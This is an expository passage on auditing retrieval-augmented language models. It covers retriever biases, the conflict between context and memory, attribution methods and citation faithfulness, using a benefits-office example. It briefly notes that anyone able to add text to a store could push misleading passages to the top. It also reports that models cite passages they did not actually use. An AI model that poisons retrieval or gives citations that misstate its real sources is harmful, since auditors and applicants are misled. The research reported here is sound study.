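Controlled experiments can reveal tendencies that individual scores do not. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues compared the scores of paired passages that differed in one respect. Dense retrievers generally scored a passage higher if it was short, had the key sentence at the beginning, used exactly the same form of a name as the query, or repeated that name.

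The researchers then combined several of these features. In each pair, one passage repeated the name from the query without containing the answer, and the other contained the answer in a sentence surrounded by unrelated text. Each of the eight retrievers they tested scored the passage with the answer higher in at most 8% of the 250 pairs. They designed the pairs to be difficult, so this is not the failure rate of ordinary searches. But these biases could still be a problem with official manuals, which often have short pages with headings like "Late applications" and put the exceptions at the end of long sections. Anyone who can add text to a store could also exploit the biases to push a misleading passage to the top.

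A more troubling bias for auditors comes from what the encoder learned before it was trained to search. Most encoders start out as language models, so they already associate questions with likely answers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this affects the ranking. They wrote pairs of sentences identical except for the answer, and measured how strongly each retriever's underlying network predicted one answer over the other. In all eight retrievers, the sentence with the predicted answer tended to have a larger advantage when the prediction was stronger, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive when that sentence stated a different relationship from the one in the query.

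The researchers used short artificial sentences and only cases where the network favoured the standard answer, so the size of the effect in a real manual is unknown. They note that the bias could bring up outdated answers when facts change. If the office extends its deadline from 30 days to 60 but leaves an old page in the store, an encoder that learned to associate late applications with 30 days might rank the old page first. The log would then contain a genuine manual page supporting the 30-day limit, and an auditor could mistake it for independent evidence even though the encoder's weights had helped to select it.

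### How much a single vector can hold

Some researchers have argued that dense retrieval also has a mathematical limit, because it compresses every passage into one vector of fixed length. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a store of n documents in which every possible set of k documents is the right result for some query. If each set must outscore all other documents by at least 2γ, the number of dimensions d has to satisfy

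d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With γ = 0.1 and 10 million documents, the minimum is 14 dimensions for sets of two but 4,257 for sets of 1,000, slightly more than the largest vectors in common research use.

LIMIT, a dataset built to test real retrievers, contains 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Each query asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. Single-vector retrievers struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100, while BM25 was close to perfect. In a smaller version that replaced the original words with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the dense retrievers.

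Later work suggests that the number of dimensions is usually not the main problem. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that vectors can separate right from wrong documents almost as well as vectors with any number of dimensions could, if their own number of dimensions grows in proportion to k log n. Here n is the number of documents and k is the number relevant to a query. For a given k, multiplying the number of documents by 1,000 therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions. Vectors of ordinary size should have more than enough dimensions for a benefits manual, where an answer might need two or three passages out of a few thousand.

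Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the difficulty to how queries are encoded. They kept the stored document vectors fixed and, for each query, calculated a vector that would retrieve as many of the correct documents as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the correct documents, while vectors from trained encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. On LIMIT, one large encoder learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries.

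The office could use the same calculation to investigate its missing passage. If some query vector would have ranked both the limit and the waiver near the top, the stored vectors were adequate and the encoder converted the query badly. The office would then know which component to replace, but not what in the query caused the bad conversion.

### Making the match readable

Several methods try to combine a dense retriever's flexibility with something closer to BM25's table. A learned sparse retriever keeps one dimension for each word in a vocabulary but has a neural network set the weights. It can give a passage about a "dispensation" some weight for "waiver", even if the passage never uses that word. An official could then see that "waiver" contributed, say, 2.1 to the score, but not why the network assigned that weight. Weller and colleagues also say it is unclear how to apply sparse models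 when a query and a relevant passage share neither words nor paraphrases.

Token-level matching, which the ColBERT family of retrievers uses, stores a vector for every token instead of one for the whole passage. It finds the best match in the passage for each query token and adds up those scores:

score(q, d) = Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> (q<sub>i</sub> · d<sub>j</sub>)

An official could see that "late" in the query matched "overdue" in the passage and how much that pair contributed. On LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues found that a trained retriever of this kind returned 99.8% of the correct documents for new queries. But a readable match can still be a poor one. When Fayyaz and colleagues combined several biases in one test, a ColBERT model preferred the passage with the answer only 7.6% of the time.

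The same researchers also made ordinary dense scores partly readable. They used a method called DecompX to divide each score among pairs of query and document tokens, and displayed the result as a heatmap. In one example, "esteban gomez" in the query failed to match "estevao gomes" in the document. Such heatmaps helped them identify the biases they later tested. The office could learn from one that "late" contributed heavily and "application" hardly at all, but not why training had produced those weights.

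Making the search more accurate can also make it less transparent. Many systems pass the first results to a reranker, a model that reads the query and the passages together. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, all 46 documents and 1,000 queries from a small version of LIMIT, and it answered every query correctly. But using a language model to choose the evidence adds another decision, and the log records only the choice, not the reasons for it.

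### When the model writes the queries

In the systems described so far, the software searches once, using the user's question. Many current systems are agents, in which the language model decides whether to search, writes the queries, reads the results and may search again. The log becomes longer, and a larger share of it records the model's own choices.

Those choices vary widely. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four companies' models the same 1,000 prompts in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The instructions a company gives its model can cause part of such a difference. When the researchers gave another OpenAI model, o4-mini, a published copy of GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That was still more than three times as many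 as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the gap between the two came from the models themselves. If a benefits model answers without searching, the office has to audit it as a parametric model, whatever its document store contains.

The wording of a query can sometimes show what led to it. Ning and Martins (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.4 million search requests from agents and found that, on average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in earlier search results. This shows where a word could have come from, but the model might have used it anyway. The remaining words could come from the conversation, the model's reasoning or its weights, and Amani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot perfectly separate these origins. The commercial platforms also do not disclose how they rank results, so an outside auditor can save what a platform returned but cannot rerun the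 ranking. The platforms return different sites too. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's.

Long search logs are also hard to read. One agent in *SearchAtlas* (2026), by Sang, Li and colleagues, typically made about 100 searches for each difficult question. The researchers turned such logs into graphs that connect each query to the earlier results it drew on and to the final answer. A language model identifies most of these connections, and its graphs agreed well with 100 drawn by hand (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The graphs also mark facts that appear in neither the question nor any earlier result and so probably came from the agent's weights. Scores based on the graphs correctly predicted whether an answer was right 78% of the time, compared with 74% for a language model that read the full log.

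At the benefits office, such a graph could flag a query for "30-day filing limit" if neither the case file nor the earlier results mentioned 30 days. It could not show why the agent never searched for waivers. Sang and colleagues caution that their method recovers only what can be seen in the log, and an influence that kept the model from writing a query may leave no text there.

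## Whether an answer comes from the retrieved text or from the weights

Suppose the search works, and the log at the benefits office shows that the model received the page with the 30-day limit. If the model answers "30 days", the number may still have come from its weights, like "Berlin" in Wallat and colleagues' example. A language model computes every token from the prompt and the weights together, with no separate modes for reading and remembering. If many offices use a 30-day limit, training has probably made "30" a likely word in any sentence about late applications, whatever limit this office's manual contains.

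When the retrieved text and the model's weights support the same answer, no one can tell from the answer alone which one it came from, so researchers have mostly studied cases where the two conflict.

### When the text and the weights disagree

The simplest experiment puts a false statement in front of a question. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion weights, that the capital of Poland is London, for example, and then asked them for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53), partly because small models often had no stored answer to give. Several small models could not name the author of a single book without help, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, the prompt was not overriding stored knowledge.

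The wording of the question strongly affected whether an answer came from the text or from the weights. For one 14-billion-weight model, replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers that came from its weights by 95 percentage points. A fluent passage elaborating the false claim made all 31 models more likely to adopt it. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false claim and the question, made some models more likely to adopt the claim and others less likely. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between text and memory isn't a stable property of a model. An office that tests its system with one phrasing therefore learns little about how the system will respond to another.

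Commercial models of early 2026 almost always followed the text they were given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and to about 71% for the most widely known facts. A benefits model that mentions a 30-day limit early in a conversation, before searching the manual, may therefore be harder to correct than one that searches first.

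Instructions had an even larger effect. When the prompt restricted the models to the document, all five models in the study gave its false answer essentially every time. Under instructions to use their own knowledge, with the same document still provided, they gave the false answer at rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.5 to 71% for DeepSeek V3. An auditor trying to work out where an answer came from therefore needs a record that includes the instructions.

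Jeripity Venkata also tries to reconcile two earlier results. Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found that they followed the text about 96% of the time. The first group swapped a name inside an existing passage, so other details still fitted the original name. The second used model-written passages that supported the false answer. That difference may well explain the gap, but Jeripity Venkata's experiments did not vary how coherent the passages were, so they do not test this explanation.

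Strict instructions can keep a model from using stored knowledge even when the retrieved text is useless. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model told to answer only from the context. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, about six points more than with the passages the system normally retrieved. An auditor might accept that loss of accuracy, since a model that declines to answer when the passages are irrelevant is less likely to be drawing the answers it does give from its weights.

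Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) report in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* that models frequently override their evidence. They split questions into smaller ones and had three models answer each from the evidence alone, from evidence plus memory, and from memory alone. They classed the evidence as overridden when the evidence-only answer failed and one of the others succeeded, which happened for 28.4% of the medical sub-questions and 42.3% of those from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge benchmark. The same pattern would appear if the passages were relevant but incomplete and the model had good reason to go beyond them, so the percentages probably include both situations.

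All of these conflicts are also partly artificial. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that direct contradictions between memory and text are rare in documents that systems actually retrieve, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models disregard the text. The same research group also found that retrieved text was less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change often than about facts that never change. Just after the benefits office moves a deadline, when it most needs the model to follow the manual, the model may therefore be most likely to answer from memory instead.

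### Following the answer through the network

These experiments compare outputs, but a few research groups have looked at the calculations that produce them. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied ATLAS, a system whose developers trained the language model and retriever together. In one example, they asked it for the capital of Sweden. ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95 when the passage named Milan as Sweden's capital, and "Stockholm" when the passage named Milan as the capital of Italy. But it also answered "Milan", with a probability of 0.98, when the passage stated only that Milan had become well known in Sweden. In that case the passage evidently caused the answer without supporting it, which is the reverse of citing a source that supports the answer but that the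 model didn't use.

To find out which parts of the network were responsible, Farahani and Johansson used causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching. They copied internal values, one at a time, from a run with the false name in the passage into a run with the original passage, and measured the model's preference for the false answer as

Y = log [ P(false answer | passage) / P(true answer | passage) ]

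The change in Y, called the indirect effect, measures how much of the switch to the false answer passes through the copied component. This effect was large at the tokens of the false name and close to zero almost everywhere else in the passage.

A second experiment tested what makes the model treat a passage as relevant. The researchers added noise to the passage's subject ("Sweden") or relation ("capital of"), then restored internal values one at a time. The subject and relation mattered most in the early layers, and the name itself had more influence in later layers. Farahani and Johansson interpret this as the model first checking whether the passage is relevant, then copying from it. They used only questions that ATLAS could answer correctly both with and without a passage. Most of the passages were template sentences, though passages from ATLAS's own retriever gave similar results. They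 also caution that ATLAS learned to handle poor passages during training, so an ordinary model with passages pasted into its prompt may behave differently.

Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested two ordinary models, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. Earlier research had traced the recall of stored facts to the last token of the question's subject. With no passage in the prompt, the internal values at that token strongly affected the answer. Adding a passage shrank this effect about tenfold in Llama 2 and 35-fold in Phi-2. The researchers also blocked the network from passing information from the subject to the position where it produces the answer. This lowered the answer's probability by 20% and 25% in the two models without a passage, but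 by less than 5% with one. They describe the models as taking a "shortcut" through the passage, a description also used in an earlier version of the study, *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024).

The figures show that the recall route is no longer necessary once a passage is present, but it is harder to establish whether that route still contributes. If the answer can reach the output by either of two routes, blocking one will have little effect even when both normally contribute, just as deleting one of two duplicate documents may change nothing. The passages were also probably clearer than a page from a real manual, because GPT-4 wrote them for the experiment.

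An auditor might still be able to identify the source of an answer by monitoring the right components of the model. Some researchers have proposed that certain attention heads, which move information between tokens, specialise in context and others in memory. However, Fouilhé and colleagues cite work in which such heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between context and memory. A monitor that tracks a fixed set of heads could then misidentify the source.

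In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) made three small models switch between copying an answer from the supplied text and recalling one from their weights. They wrote pairs of sentences that contained the same false answer, one relevant to the question and one not, and averaged each model's activations over thousands of examples of each kind. They then used the difference between the two averages as a direction in the model's activation space. Adding a multiple of this direction while a model processed a convincing false passage made it ignore the passage and recall the true answer in up to 66%, 74% and 25% of cases for the three models on one benchmark. Subtracting it made the models copy from vague passages they would otherwise have ignored, in up to 34%, 46% and 15% of cases.

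Farahani and colleagues describe copying as easier to induce than recall. It needed an intervention only a tenth as strong and worked at several places in the prompt, whereas restoring recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the output less fluent. The experiment is good evidence that something in these networks controls the choice and that outsiders can manipulate it, but it doesn't show which source a model used when nobody has intervened.

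### Replacing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues avoided the network's internals and measured the outcome directly, using passages from a real retriever. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a question, let the model answer from five retrieved passages, and find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Replace that value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles. Discard the case if the value also appears in the question.
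3. Ask the question again with the edited passages.
4. Classify the answer as coming from the context if it contains the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original. If it contains neither, or contains both without objecting to the source, leave the case undecided.

They put 800 questions from ASQA, a question-answering benchmark, to five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

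| Model | Decided answers | From memory | Rate | Cases where the model disputed the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 498 | 6 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 417 | 27 | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 456 | 38 | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 426 | 35 | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 420 | 56 | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 446 | 70 | 15.7% | 0.9% |

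In one case where the answer came from memory, the edited passages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two of those passages. In another case, the same model followed the edit and dated the first iPhone to 1967. That date was wrong, but the citation correctly identified its source. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion weights, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages, so the presence of a citation did not show which of the two sources an answer came from.

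Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, though the smallest and largest models account for most of the trend and the differences among the top three are within the margin of error. Model family matters at least as much as size. Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the similarly sized Qwen model and higher than that of a Qwen model almost twice as large. Abbas and colleagues suggest that even larger models would be more affected, but they did not test any. The commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed a lone false sentence 97 to 99% of the time, which gives some reason to doubt that the rate keeps rising, though the prompts differed too much for a direct comparison.

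Abbas and colleagues had not anticipated one kind of answer from the largest Qwen model. In about a quarter of its cases, the model gave both the false value and the value it had stored, and noted that the source looked wrong. Asked when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave 2029, the year in the edited passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high. The researchers at first discarded such answers because they contained both values, but now count them as coming from the context because they assert the edited value. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. These answers are the most useful in the experiment for an auditor, because they show both values and the disagreement between them.

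#### The missed titles

The researchers' first figures were much higher because they had replaced dates in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage about the 2016 Summer Olympics could have "2029" in its text and "2016" in its title. If a model took the year from the title, the procedure recorded the answer as memory, even though the model had used the context. In between 31% and 95% of the cases first attributed to memory, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. After the correction, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

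The researchers found the error because people checked the labels blind. An office running its own test could easily make the same mistake by changing "30 days" on the page about deadlines but missing it in a heading, a table of contents or a line in the instructions. Part of the gap between these rates and the 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported has a different cause, because they planted statements in unrelated passages and checked whether the model cited them.

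#### What the substitution measures

The definition behind these rates can misclassify a model that uses a passage but resists an implausible edit to it. If the office changed the limit in its manual from 30 days to 3,000, a model might treat the new number as a misprint and answer "30". The procedure would then count the model as having ignored the manual.

Abbas and colleagues tested for this by varying how far they moved the dates. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% at the default distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For the 14-billion-weight model, the rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. The original questions and passages were the same at every distance, so the source of the original answers cannot explain the differences. The researchers accept that they are partly measuring resistance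 to contradicting evidence, and they regard the smallest edits as the closest approximation to what they wanted to measure. The rate was also higher with four worked examples of cited answers in the prompt (12.6%) than with none (5.4%), but the number of retrieved passages made no significant difference.

The opposite error is harder to measure. If a model adopts the false value, the edited passage can determine its answer. But the original passage agreed with the model's stored knowledge, so the first answer may have come from the weights, with or without help from the text. The edit also replaces agreement with conflict, and a model may handle the two differently. The rates are therefore weaker evidence about where the first answer came from than about whether the model would follow the text if it changed, which is what a benefits office needs to know before it amends its manual.

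Three annotators judged 120 of the answers without seeing the labels, and their majority verdict agreed with the procedure 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the procedure attributed the answer to the passages and the annotators to memory, mostly because the answer followed the passage but also included objections to it.

### Scoring the influence of each passage

Each substitution requires generating a new answer and tests only one fact. Several research groups have tried to score every passage's influence on an existing answer. They generally keep the answer fixed and calculate its probability under a different prompt.

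**Leave-one-out** deletes one passage at a time and records how much the answer's log-probability falls. Suppose the model received the manual's page on deadlines and an FAQ that repeats the 30-day limit. In this invented example, the probability of "30" is 0.96 with both in the prompt, 0.94 without the deadlines page, 0.95 without the FAQ, and 0.40 without either. The log-probability falls by 0.02 without the page and 0.01 without the FAQ, which makes both look irrelevant, but it falls by 0.88 when both are removed.

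Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with such duplicates by averaging a passage's effect over every possible order of adding the passages. In the example, the page would get 0.44 and the list 0.43, which add up to the full 0.88 apart from rounding. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra passage, and each combination needs another run of the model. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, identify this computation as the main obstacle to using Shapley values in retrieval systems and test approximations that need less of it.

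**ContextCite**, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, samples the combinations at random. It deletes a random selection of sentences from the prompt, recalculates the probability p of the original answer, and repeats this, typically 32 to 256 times. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] ≈ b + w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>v<sub>d</sub>

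Here v<sub>i</sub> is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was missing, and the fitted weight w<sub>i</sub> is the sentence's score. The left-hand side maps probabilities from between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, where a linear formula fits better. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This let the researchers score a 98-sentence text with just 32 deletions.

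Without the push towards zero, the formula would give the two duplicate passages weights of about 1.9 and 1.7, so both would show up as influential. But a sum cannot express that either passage alone is enough, and the fitted formula would predict a probability of 0.58 with both removed, when the true figure is 0.40. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test how well their scores predict the effect of further deletions, which directly tests influence on the answer's probability. If a statement came from the model's weights, the method should in principle attribute it to none of the sentences.

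**ARC-JSD** goes back to deleting one sentence at a time, but it compares the model's full distribution over possible next tokens, not only the probability of the chosen words. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate this distribution at each position in the answer, with and without the sentence. They then add up the Jensen-Shannon divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ and are zero for identical distributions. They credit the sentence whose removal produces the largest total.

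**MIRAGE**, by Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, has two stages. It first removes all the passages and looks for answer tokens whose predicted distribution shifts sharply:

m<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> P<sub>with</sub>(t) · log [ P<sub>with</sub>(t) / P<sub>without</sub>(t) ]

The sum runs over all possible tokens t at position i of the answer. If m<sub>i</sub> is high, MIRAGE finds the token the model would have preferred without the passages. Suppose the model wrote "30" but would otherwise have written "60". MIRAGE then uses gradients to calculate how much a small change to each token in the passages would alter the gap between the probabilities of "30" and "60". The tokens with the largest effect identify the passages to cite. Words like "the" and "is", which the model would have written anyway,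 get no citation.

**Learned attention weights** reduce the computation needed for scoring. When a model computes a token, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it takes from each. The average of these weights measures influence accurately in some models but is badly wrong in others, since many heads attend to text that has little to do with the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that instead learns a coefficient for each head from a training set of random deletions. A passage's score is the sum of its attention weights, each multiplied by its head's coefficient. After training, scoring a new answer requires no deletions, and the results are about as reliable as those of methods that delete text for every answer.

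The simplest method compares the probability of a single token with and without the retrieved text. In the invented example, the probability of "30" rises from 0.40 without the passages to 0.96 with them, a modest change. If the office had an unusual limit of 37 days, the probability of "37" might rise from 0.01 to 0.96. A larger increase makes it more likely that the passages supplied the number.

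Developers have not always tested whether these methods identify the passages a model used, which is what an auditor would want to know. Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD identified the right sentence about 10.7% more accurately than its rivals, counting a sentence as right if the benchmark's labels listed it as containing the evidence. MIRAGE agreed up to 86.7% of the time with human annotators, who had judged whether a document supported the answer. A method could do well on both tests by finding supporting passages that the model never used.

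### Ten methods on the same answers

Abbas and colleagues' substitutions provide a different kind of label, which they used to compare ten methods on the same claims. They reimplemented the quantity each method calculates and measured how well it distinguished between answers from memory and answers that followed the passages. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

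| What the method measures | Number of methods | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token when all passages are removed | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same change over the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of deleting passages or keeping only some of them | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Support for the claim, or preference between text and memory | 2 | 0.46–0.51 |

Methods that delete single passages scored about 0.6. The researchers also ran the published version of ContextCite on one model, where it scored 0.507. They argue that deletion measures something different, because removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once and doesn't force the model to choose between two values. If other passages or the weights contain the same fact, the probability hardly changes, whichever source the model relied on. Measuring a single token works better than measuring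 a sentence because only one of a dozen or so tokens carries the disputed value, and averaging over the rest dilutes the signal.

In tests by Abbas and colleagues, support checking, the standard way to verify citations, did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the retrieved text or from the weights. The checker, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, failed even though it used the best-matching passage. Three other checkers did no better. The researchers argue that the failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

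That argument holds for ordinary use, where the manual contains the 30-day limit and even a perfect checker would approve the citation. It explains the experimental result less well. The substitution had removed the true value from every passage, so an answer from memory contradicted the passage it cited, and a careful reader comparing the two dates would have noticed. The checkers missed the contradiction, and on one model they rated the answers from memory as *better* supported, at 0.329 on average against 0.214. So the experiment also exposes an ordinary weakness of these checkers. A simple comparison of numbers might fix it, but would not help when the passage and the weights agree.

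### What the model knew and what it used

The best methods in the comparison also have a limitation. Abbas and colleagues separated the signal into its parts and found that probabilities calculated with the passages in the prompt carried no usable information about the answer's source, because the model gives its answer a high probability whether or not it had already stored the fact. The useful information came from probabilities calculated without the passages, which are fairly high when the model has stored the fact and lower when it hasn't.

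The signal therefore measures what the model could produce unaided, and many models can do this for facts they also read in the passages. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model could produce the value without any passages for 220 of its claims. By the substitution test, 13.2% of these came from memory, more than four times the 2.9% rate among the 205 claims where it could not. But in the other 191 of the 220 cases, the model followed the edited passage even though it had the true value stored. Among the claims whose values it could produce unaided, the detector's score fell to 0.651.

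If the 30-day limit is a common rule, for example, the model can probably produce it unaided, and the detector will flag every citation to the deadlines page as suspect, even when the page determined the answer. In deployment the detector would also have to find the suspicious value itself. When Abbas and colleagues had it scan every number in an answer, its score on that model dropped from 0.760 to 0.668. They tested only signals from the model's output probabilities, so its attention or internal activations might still show whether an answer came from the page or from the weights.

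### When a warning is worth issuing

A detector with a score near 0.8 sounds useful, but most answers do follow the passages, so even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose the system attaches a warning to b citations, and a proportion p of those warnings, called the precision, is justified. Let a false warning cost 1 unit, and let c be the cost of leaving a misleading citation unmarked. The net gain is

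b · [ p·c − (1 − p) ] = b · [ p(1 + c) − 1 ]

which is positive only if p > 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1 and more than half of the warnings have to be right. The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues observed was 0.45, for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Out of 100 warnings, 45 would correct a misleading citation and 55 would cast doubt on an honest one, for a net loss of 10. On none of the six models did warnings make the citations more honest overall.

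The result depends on c, which is a judgment about consequences. A false warning takes an official a few minutes to check in the manual, while a misleading citation could hide that the system is still applying an old deadline. If the office considers a misleading citation three times as bad as a false warning, the required precision falls to 0.25, and the same 100 warnings bring a net gain of 80. At that ratio, warnings reduced the total harm from errors by 32% for the 14-billion-weight model, by 7% and 3% for two of the other models, and not at all for the remaining three.

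The detector needs only two passes through the model per answer and generates no new text. This takes roughly a hundredth of the computation of a substitution, so a system could apply the detector to everything it writes. For a single contested refusal, the difference in computation hardly matters, and the office can run the substitution itself, repeating it several times because the output varies. The detector also needs token probabilities, which providers of closed models generally do not release, whereas a substitution needs only the edited manual and a new answer.

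## Whether a citation names the passage that was used

A substitution can show that the 30-day limit came from the retrieved text. But the benefits office's model usually receives several passages, and it may take the limit from one and cite another. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal will open the cited section, so she needs that section to support the decision. An official who wants to correct the page behind a wrong answer needs the citation to name the page the model used.

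### How systems produce citations

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides citation methods into two groups. In one, called intrinsic attribution, the language model writes the citations along with the answer. It predicts the tokens in a marker such as "[2]" the same way it predicts words. Developers teach the model to cite by giving it annotated examples, either in training or in the prompt. Nothing in this process forces the number to match the passage that supplied the words.

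In extrinsic attribution, the system writes the answer first and matches sources to it afterwards. A separate program compares each sentence with the passages and attaches the number of the best match. The program may count shared words, which is quick but requires someone to decide how much overlap is enough. It may instead use an entailment model, like the support checkers that Abbas and colleagues tested, which is more accurate but struggles when a sentence needs two sources. For example, "Refuse late applications unless the office has granted a waiver" would need two sources if the deadline and the exception were on different pages.

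Wallat and colleagues describe citations added after the answer is written as unfaithful by design, because they are matched to the answer without regard to how the model produced it. Citations that the model writes itself may reflect what it used, but this isn't guaranteed.

Qian and colleagues' own system assigns the citation numbers earlier. The model writes a separate answer from each useful passage, and an entailment model discards any statement that the passage does not support. The software labels the remaining statements with the passage's number, and the model merges them into one answer. This improved the citations in tests on five open models. At the benefits office, only the deadlines page would be in the prompt when the model wrote "30 days", so the software would label the statement with that page's number. But the model could have taken the figure from its weights, and the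 statement would still pass the entailment check.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

Most measurements of deployed systems test only whether citations are correct. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of the results page. A classifier found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. Because it was stricter than human coders, the researchers adjusted the estimate to 56.7%, give or take roughly 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In response to a parent's question about whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

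Other tests of the same product produced better results. Agnoli and colleagues compare theirs with Xu and colleagues' *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which found only 11% of claims unsupported. That study used simpler, non-medical questions and a language model as the judge. Oumi, the company that developed the classifier Agnoli and colleagues used, found 67% of statements supported. Oumi also checked whole answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked pages rose from 37% when Google used Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, although the newer model was more accurate.

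Agnoli and colleagues likewise found that accuracy and citation support can differ. They graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and the grades had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the citations supported the text. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The researchers suggest that Gemini may be answering largely from its weights, that it may be writing the answer first and finding sources afterwards, or that the web pages may be out of date. They could not tell which explanation was right. Errors by the automatic graders would also weaken any real correlation, so the result is only weak evidence about where the answers came from.

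Research agents, which search many times and write long reports, have similar problems. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, checking whether each cited link opened, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, so a reader who opens a link and skims the page will usually see nothing wrong. But the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 among these models.

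More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are probably somewhat too low, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge, another language model, counted uncertain cases as failures. But neither choice explains why support fell while almost all the links still worked and almost all the cited pages were still relevant.

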